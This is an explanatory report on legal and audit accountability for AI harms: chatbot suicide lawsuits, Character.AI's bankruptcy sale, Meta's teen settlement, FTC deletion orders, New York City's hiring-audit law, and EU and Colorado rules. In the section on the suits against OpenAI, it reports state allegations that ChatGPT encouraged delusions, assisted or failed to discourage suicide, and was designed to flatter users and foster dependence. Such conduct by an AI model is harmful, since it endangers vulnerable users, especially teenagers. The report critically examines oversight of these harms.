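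*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits. No jury considered the questions in the right-hand column. The cases were in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the companies did not disclose the terms, according to *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Other families continued to sue. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) states that no court had found a defendant liable in the remaining cases by 13 June.

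### What bankruptcy does to a claim

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs, as well as potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

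An American bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a judge halted a case brought by two voice actors shortly before a hearing. They had accused the AI firm Lovo of training on their voices without permission. The pause doesn't normally protect other defendants, so families can usually continue suing a solvent company such as Google. The rulings on Google's liability in the Garcia case therefore matter more than they may have seemed to in 2025.

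Claimants against the bankrupt company then share what is left with its other creditors. People with injury claims are normally unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. If $30 million remains for $90 million of unsecured claims, a family with a $3 million claim gets $1 million, though insurance may add to that.

Character.AI's assets have not fetched much in bankruptcy. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration that brought the total above $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The cash and Disney's bid total $44.7 million, which is less than the company's debts even before costs are deducted. Google's 2024 deal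 with the company was worth about $2.7 billion, some 60 times as much.

The buyer also wants to avoid liability for old claims. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which normally means that creditors must seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. According to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction raised its price, required a court order finding that the buyer had no liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale closed. The contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after the sale.

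State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have tried to attach conditions to the sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes their October notice to the court, in which they sought age checks that don't rely on users' stated birthdays, the removal of characters posing as therapists or doctors, and a chance for all users to delete their data. The company had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as under 18, but the states pointed out that a buyer could reverse this. Only Kentucky had sued by then. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general later moved to block the sale.

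The company replies that the buyer will run the app and is not simply buying data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it promises not to transfer the accounts of users under 18 or their data. The states say that many children probably appear in its records as adults, so their chats would still go to the buyer. The promise also creates a problem for families who have not yet sued, because the chats it withholds may be their best evidence. The court could protect both the children's privacy and the families' evidence by having an independent party keep a sealed copy of the chats.

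The judge is due to hear arguments on the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't explain how the company will treat the lawsuits, so nobody outside the case can yet estimate what the families will get.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI now faces far more litigation than Character.AI did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints over two days in October 2026. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had already sued in June. Of the five private suits, four are on behalf of people whom OpenAI's products allegedly harmed, and one is a proposed class action over children's data.

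The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. As examples, they allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, encouraged delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of designing chatbots to flatter users and make them dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

A state suing over deceptive claims can compare what the company told parents with the company's own test results. It generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death. A family suing over an injury has to prove what happened to one person, so it needs the chat logs, the medical history and some way to rule out other causes. The states may therefore win more easily, but a win would not establish how many people ChatGPT injured.

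Many of the earlier private suits have been combined in one coordinated proceeding in California, and the lawyers expect the four new injury cases to join them. This lets the families share evidence and saves OpenAI from producing the same documents repeatedly. The attorneys general filed separately, so courts in nine states could reach different conclusions about much the same conduct. By early December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a final judgment holding OpenAI or Character.AI liable for a user's psychological injury or suicide.

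### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' suits against OpenAI resemble earlier ones against Meta, which concerned social media and its recommendation algorithms rather than chatbots. On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in California, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain the terms in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

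The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, but only $12 billion is guaranteed. Most of the remaining roughly $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap agreeing to similar restrictions and payments. The money goes to the states, which can spend it on after-school programmes, youth mental health and other remedies. A teenager who developed an eating disorder gets no payment from this settlement, though individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

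Meta must limit teenagers' access at night and let them switch to a chronological, non-personalised feed. It must also hide like counts on posts by default for teenagers and, within a year, distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. Meta can keep infinite scroll, which loads new posts as a user reaches the end.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta does all this. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices jointly choose the auditor, who can see raw data and internal documents, talk to staff, and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The settlement uses the term "third-party auditor", but under the definitions used here, the auditor is third-party only if it has no contract with Meta.

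This is much better access than most outside auditors get. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may learn that Meta has complied without seeing the figures behind that conclusion. The auditor's task is to check compliance, and Meta could make every required change without teenagers becoming any healthier. To find out whether their health improves, somebody would have to measure their sleep, distress or compulsive use before and after the changes.

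### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

A regulator can also order a company to stop using a system. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and that it produced thousands of false matches. According to the FTC, staff followed customers, told them to leave or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl, and false matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid disputed the allegations.

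Under the order, Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them. The FTC had already used this remedy in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent, and in 2022, when it made the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, delete algorithms built on children's data. Requiring a company to delete the models as well as the data prevents it from continuing to benefit from data it used unlawfully.

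Deleting a model prevents its owner from using it again but does not compensate the people it has already harmed. The FTC's order against Rite Aid included no compensation for the customers its staff had searched. In 2021, the Supreme Court also narrowed the FTC's power to obtain refunds, ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not recover money for consumers through its main route to a court order. Deletion can also destroy evidence, because an auditor cannot rerun old cases through a deleted model. A regulator should therefore have a secure copy kept until the victims' claims are over.

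Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, three years before the ban, so the order came too late to stop the harm, though it did prevent the company from using the system again.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC can compel answers without first surviving a motion to dismiss, but the inquiry is not a finding that any of the companies broke the law.

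### Lawsuits as a way to learn about harm

A lawsuit can uncover documents that no outside auditor could obtain, and it can make executives testify under oath. In the Meta case, a former child safety leader at the company testified in open court within days of the trial starting. But most cases settle before trial, and court orders often keep the documents secret. Garcia's case took about 15 months to reach a settlement in principle, and the public still doesn't know whether the app was defective or what the company's own tests had found.

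Families may have good reasons to accept a confidential settlement. It brings money sooner, avoids the risk of losing in court, and spares parents from hearing lawyers argue in public that their child was already ill. The secrecy mainly harms other people, such as parents whose children use the same app and researchers trying to work out how often it causes injury. As a compromise, a settlement could keep the payment and the family's medical details private but disclose the design faults, the affected versions and the changes the company has made. Companies would probably pay less for such a settlement, because other claimants could use the information.

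Litigation can also discourage companies from measuring harm. OpenAI's published estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning was useful to researchers, but it also gave claimants evidence that the company knew of the risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise other companies not to make such estimates. Courts can weaken this incentive by treating failure to investigate an obvious danger as negligence.

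Victims may also get less money if they settle before the documents come out. Robodebt's victims settled once before the royal commission uncovered what officials had known and once after, and the second settlement offered over four times as much compensation.

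## Making audits compulsory and their findings binding

A lawsuit may reveal little about the harm an AI system does, because the company can settle out of court and keep its evidence private, or may never have measured the harm. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by requiring audits of certain systems whether or not anyone sues.

An enforceable audit rule must specify what triggers an audit, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, what becomes public, and what the deployer must do about a bad result. Raji and colleagues use a similar list to compare audits in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. New York City's law on hiring software, which took effect in July 2023, is a useful test case because researchers and state officials have since examined how it works.

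### What triggers an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rule, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule other conclusions.

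The comparison of weights produces odd results. Suppose one employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and gives 30% each to an interview and a work sample. The law applies because the score outweighs each of the other two. A second employer gives the score and the interview 50% each. The score matters more here, but it doesn't outweigh the interview, so the law doesn't apply unless the employer also uses the score to overrule the interviewers.

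Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell the city how they decided. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that a job seeker could apply to two employers that use the same vendor's software and have the protection of an audit at only one. They would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Outsiders could check much more easily whether a system meets that definition.

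The other trigger for an audit is the passage of time. Neither a major software update nor a run of complaints requires a new audit, so an employer could in principle rely for months on an audit of a version it no longer uses. The audit also needs to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could pass.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The city's rule bars anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a substantial financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor, which makes this a second-party audit under the definitions used here. The auditor needs no licence and may take a job with the vendor soon after the audit ends.

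An auditor who depends on clients for the next contract has a reason to please them. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this can matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Certain industrial plants had to commission a pollution audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor from firms the state regulator had approved. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years:

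1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant had no control over the money.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%, so the auditors had missed at least 88% of the offenders. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

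Firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the old results. But because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

A city could copy the first two changes fairly easily. Suppose 400 employers each pay $20,000 a year into a fund. The fund pays for 400 audits at $18,000 each ($7.2 million) and spends the remaining $800,000 on repeating 40 of them at $20,000 each. If an auditor falsifies five reports in a year, this one-in-ten random check has a 41% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). That is probably enough to deter falsification if auditors who are caught lose the right to work.

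The repeat checks are harder to transfer. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney, but someone checking an audit of hiring software depends on records the employer supplies. If the second auditor receives the same selective data as the first, the second audit will repeat the first one's errors. To avoid this, the checker would have to draw a new sample from the full decision log and run it through a saved copy of the model. Gujarat's plants also had legal limits to meet and a regulator that could punish them, so more truthful auditing gave them a reason to pollute less.

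Licensing auditors is a more common proposal than changing who pays them. There is a case for it in a field this new. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, cite a survey in which only 37% of self-identified algorithm-auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. But Gujarat's auditors already had the regulator's approval when they missed most of the offenders. Licensing can keep out unqualified people, and the regulator can revoke a licence, but auditors still have an incentive to please the client.

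### What the auditor can see

Cen and Alur observe that the law doesn't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can meet the minimum with a table of how many people from each group applied, how many the tool selected, and the resulting impact ratios. The auditor doesn't have to inspect the model or read any rejected applications.

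The table must normally use data from real use, but it may combine data from several employers. Suppose nine employers each select 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, while a tenth selects 50 of 100 men and only 25 of 100 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95 in the combined data, and the tenth employer may publish that figure although its own ratio is 0.5.

Missing data can hide a low ratio too. In one of the rule's examples, the tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the employer didn't know. If 22 of them were Black and unsuccessful, and none of the rest affected the comparison, the ratio would fall to 0.798.

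This happens in practice. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 bias audits they could find that had appeared by early November 2024. They conclude that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 once the missing data are taken into account.

They also criticise the audits for using measures that don't match how employers use the tools. If a tool gives scores, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. An auditor could catch this by asking the employer for the cutoff.

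### What becomes public

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, with the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the ratios. It must keep the summary posted for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

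Wright and colleagues tested how this works for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

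The study found no audit report for 95% of the employers it examined, but it doesn't show how many of them broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might have put the report where nobody could find it, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell which explanation is true. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and nobody outside could check. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that fewer than 5% of "covered employers" published an audit, but nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

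The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then didn't post the results. One employer had taken down a report showing two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This is what one would expect if employers as a group suppressed bad results, though it doesn't prove that they do.

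The city keeps no central collection of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers or auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the last, erasing the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. A public register would solve most of these problems at little cost, especially if employers also had to register the tools they considered exempt.

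### What a bad result requires

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a bad audit result but not to act on it. In one example from the law's implementing rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 applicants. An employer with this result wouldn't have to stop using the tool, find out why the scores differ, or reconsider anyone it rejected, even if the next year's audit found the same ratio.

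A rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination under other laws, and the city's human rights commission keeps its powers. The city apparently expects publicity and fear of such cases to make employers choose fairer tools.

That arrangement discourages honest reporting, because publishing a low ratio gives a future plaintiff evidence, while fixing the tool gives the employer no protection. Suppose a published ratio of 0.7 raises the chance of a $2 million lawsuit by ten percentage points, for an expected cost of $200,000. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for failing to comply at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Even if the employer had a one-in-ten chance of paying the whole fine, hiding the report would have an expected cost of about $55,000, so a purely self-interested employer would hide it.

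Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio, though they concede that any such limit is blunt and somewhat arbitrary. A fixed limit also gives employers a reason to adjust the data until the ratio just passes. It would probably be better for a ratio below 0.8 to trigger a procedure. The employer would have a deadline of, say, 60 days to explain the difference or correct the tool. It would then pay for a test on new applicants and have people reconsider anyone rejected in the meantime. An employer that did this promptly could receive some protection from penalties, but not from claims by people it had wrongly rejected.

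### How the city enforced the law

Even the duties in New York City's AI hiring law need an authority to enforce them. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

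The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving matters such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. Neither review covered employers that had published no audit.

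The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence that employers were widely breaking the law. But the department will never get that evidence by waiting for complaints it can't receive. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it.

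Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. But the priorities WilmerHale lists are mostly about pricing and subscriptions, and it mentions hiring tools mainly as something companies should inventory.

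### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act makes a bad audit result harder to ignore, but only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to commission audits. The audits can therefore cover a social network's recommendation algorithm but not a welfare agency's fraud detector.

| Question | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
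|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of a covered hiring tool, as judged by the employer | Official designation based on the number of users |
| Choice and payment | The employer or vendor chooses and pays | The platform chooses and pays |
| Access | Mainly data on applicants and outcomes | All relevant data and premises |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The audit report and the platform's response, with confidential parts removed |
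| Bad result | No required action | Adopt the recommendations, or justify refusing and take other measures |

The annual audits examine whether a platform has met its duties under the act, including assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, children and mental health. An auditor cannot have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and cannot charge a fee that depends on the result. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years. These limits are stricter than New York's, but the platform still picks the firm, the part of the system that Gujarat changed.

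If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to report how it will carry out the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. The European Commission receives both this report and the audit report, and can open its own investigation, which can end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The auditor doesn't need the power to give orders because the Commission has that power and reads the findings.

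The act also lets researchers study the platforms without being hired by them. Since 29 October 2025, researchers at universities and other non-profit research organisations have been able to ask a national regulator for a platform's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator decides whether they qualify, and the platform can ask for changes if the request would endanger security or trade secrets. Under a separate provision, platforms must give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing this access.

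The two routes can check each other. An auditor hired by a platform might accept its figures on how often teenagers see posts about self-harm, while researchers with access to the underlying data could recalculate them. However, researchers choose topics that interest them, so some harms may go unexamined. Most journalists and community groups don't qualify for access to the internal data.

### What the EU AI Act and Colorado require now

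The EU AI Act covers many systems that the Digital Services Act leaves out, including those used for hiring and public benefits. Its duties go beyond incident reporting, but most depend on the high-risk rules, which have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor a high-risk system's performance in use (Article 72) | Provider | Formally applies, but has little effect until the high-risk rules start |
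| Monitor use, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps decide about them (Article 26) | Deployer | Postponed |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights before use (Article 27) | Public bodies and some companies | Postponed |
| Receive complaints about breaches of the act (Article 85) | Market surveillance authorities | Applies |
| Explain a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Deployer | Formally applies, but has little effect until the high-risk rules start |

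The right to complain is therefore the one the public can use most fully today. Anyone with reason to think someone has broken the act can complain, for example about an AI practice it has banned since February 2025. The authority must consider the complaint when it plans its work, but this article gives the complainant no right to compensation or to a ruling on her case.

Once the high-risk rules start, a claimant will have a right to an explanation of the part a system played in a decision that seriously affected her, and of the decision's main elements. Until then, she may be able to use the EU's data protection law, which already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind some fully automated decisions. She can use the new right only if she knows that a decision was made, and the explanation can be clear and accurate even if the decision was wrong.

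None of these duties requires an outside audit. For most high-risk uses, including hiring and benefits, the provider will check its own system against the act before selling it. Monitoring by providers could produce good evidence of harm, but the providers will collect most of it themselves, and deployers may be reluctant to share embarrassing results.

Colorado has retreated further. Its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help make important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Deployers would also have had to assess each system's impact every year. The legislature delayed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027, so neither law is in force in December 2026.

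The replacement drops the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. It keeps individual rights, including notice, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data and a route to human review. These could help a person who was refused a flat because the system confused her with someone else. But a pattern of discrimination usually shows only when outcomes are compared across thousands of people, which an applicant can't do with one letter of explanation. The yearly assessments might have included that comparison, although deployers could have written them without involving anyone from outside.

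### Whether audits make harmful systems respectable

Some critics think stronger audit laws could make matters worse. An employer can advertise that its hiring tool passed a bias audit even if the tool cannot predict who will do the job well. A tool that picked candidates at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large enough sample. Gerchick and colleagues note that early news coverage described Local Law 144 as making companies prove their software free of sexism and racism, which is far more than the audits can establish. They also cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which someone tests several datasets or versions of a model and reports the most flattering result.

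Raji and colleagues give examples of companies that drew attention to fairness, which they could measure, while critics were asking about privacy or whether the product worked. One of them, HireVue, sells software for assessing job candidates and hired Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, to audit it. HireVue's control over publication led to conflicting accounts of what the audit found. If a system shouldn't exist, measuring its error rate by group may only help its owner improve the figures.

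The other complaint is that Local Law 144 relies on job seekers to find a report, understand it and decide whether to apply. Trained students often failed to find a report after clicking through more than 15 pages. A candidate can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one, so the only sure way to avoid the tool is not to apply. That choice is hardest for people who have been out of work for a long time. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports Wright and colleagues studied, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous people.

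Defenders of audits can cite cases where outsiders forced a change. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations with helping to bring about moratoriums, successful lawsuits, and recalls or redesigns of algorithms. The US government's standards institute had tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an outside audit called Gender Shades found such differences in commercial products, the institute tested for them and found that some systems were up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and African American people as they were to misidentify white men. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups brought a court case that led to a technical examination of the city's facial recognition system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the system could legally be used only to search for people on a list of fugitives, but officials had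 used it to search for more than 15,000 others. The system was declared unconstitutional.

Most of these successes came from people the audited organisation had not hired, so they support giving outsiders access more than requiring companies to commission audits. Even Local Law 144 may have changed some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the employer's staff choose, which no law requires it to measure.

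The critics are right that an audit law needs to let auditors conclude that a system should be withdrawn. An auditor who can only recommend improvements will tend to conclude that improvements are enough. The law could also require evidence that a tool works before anyone compares its results between groups, and it could make a public agency responsible for finding and reading the reports. Abolishing the audits would save job seekers some trouble but leave them with even less information.

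### Fewer than twenty audits in ten years

In much of the world, the more pressing problem is a lack of audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published outside audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade. They found fewer than twenty, or roughly ten to fifteen under the strictest definition, and no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

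The count depends on what one includes, and the researchers may have missed reports in languages they didn't search. They also have an interest in the result, since both write for Eticas, which carries out such audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithm auditors. Still, even if the true count were several times higher, most of these systems would have had no published outside scrutiny.

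Some audits remain secret. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas examined a Latin American government's system for predicting which children were at risk, whose dataset covered 3.9 million children. The system's developers had reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. But the system actually predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families. The developers had chosen this target from five options because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme.

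About three in 1,000 children did enter one, and the system caught 73% of them when it flagged the riskiest 5%. For every 100,000 children:

1. About 300 enter a separation programme, and the system flags 219 of them.
2. It misses the other 81.
3. It flags 5,000 children in all, so about 96% of those it flags are never separated from their families.

The flags aren't necessarily mistakes, since some of the 96% may still need help. But a caseworker who heard only the 0.94 figure could easily trust the system far too much. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, though its training data included none. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The Inter-American Development Bank did publish Eticas's audit of a Brazilian hospital system called Robot Laura, so the public could learn that among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's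 warnings were right 68% of the time for men but only 39% for women.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that development banks, aid agencies and foundations should require audits, since they can act before governments pass laws. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year in dedicated funding for AI in development. To their knowledge, none makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. They want funders to pay for evaluations as part of each project, focus them on what happens to people, and make them part of the checks funders already run. They also want contracts to guarantee, before anyone knows the results, that the results will be published, and they want funders to support test materials that don't depend on one company's model.

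The cost looks manageable. If funders set aside 2% of $500 million, they would have $10 million a year, enough for 100 audits at $100,000 each. That would be more than five times the number of audits the researchers found over ten years.

Medicine also offers some evidence that funders and publishers can change behaviour without a new law. In 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began refusing clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, in which the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before registration became compulsory to 8% afterwards. Other changes in medicine over the same period could explain part of that drop.

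Funders have a stake in the results, though. A bank that has paid for a child-protection system doesn't want to learn that the system misses a quarter of the children it was meant to find. An international funder prompted the audit of that system, and the report still stayed secret. Funders could deal with this by paying into a common pool that assigns auditors at random, as in Gujarat, and publishes every report itself. The pool would not cover systems that governments or companies pay for themselves, so those would still need a law.
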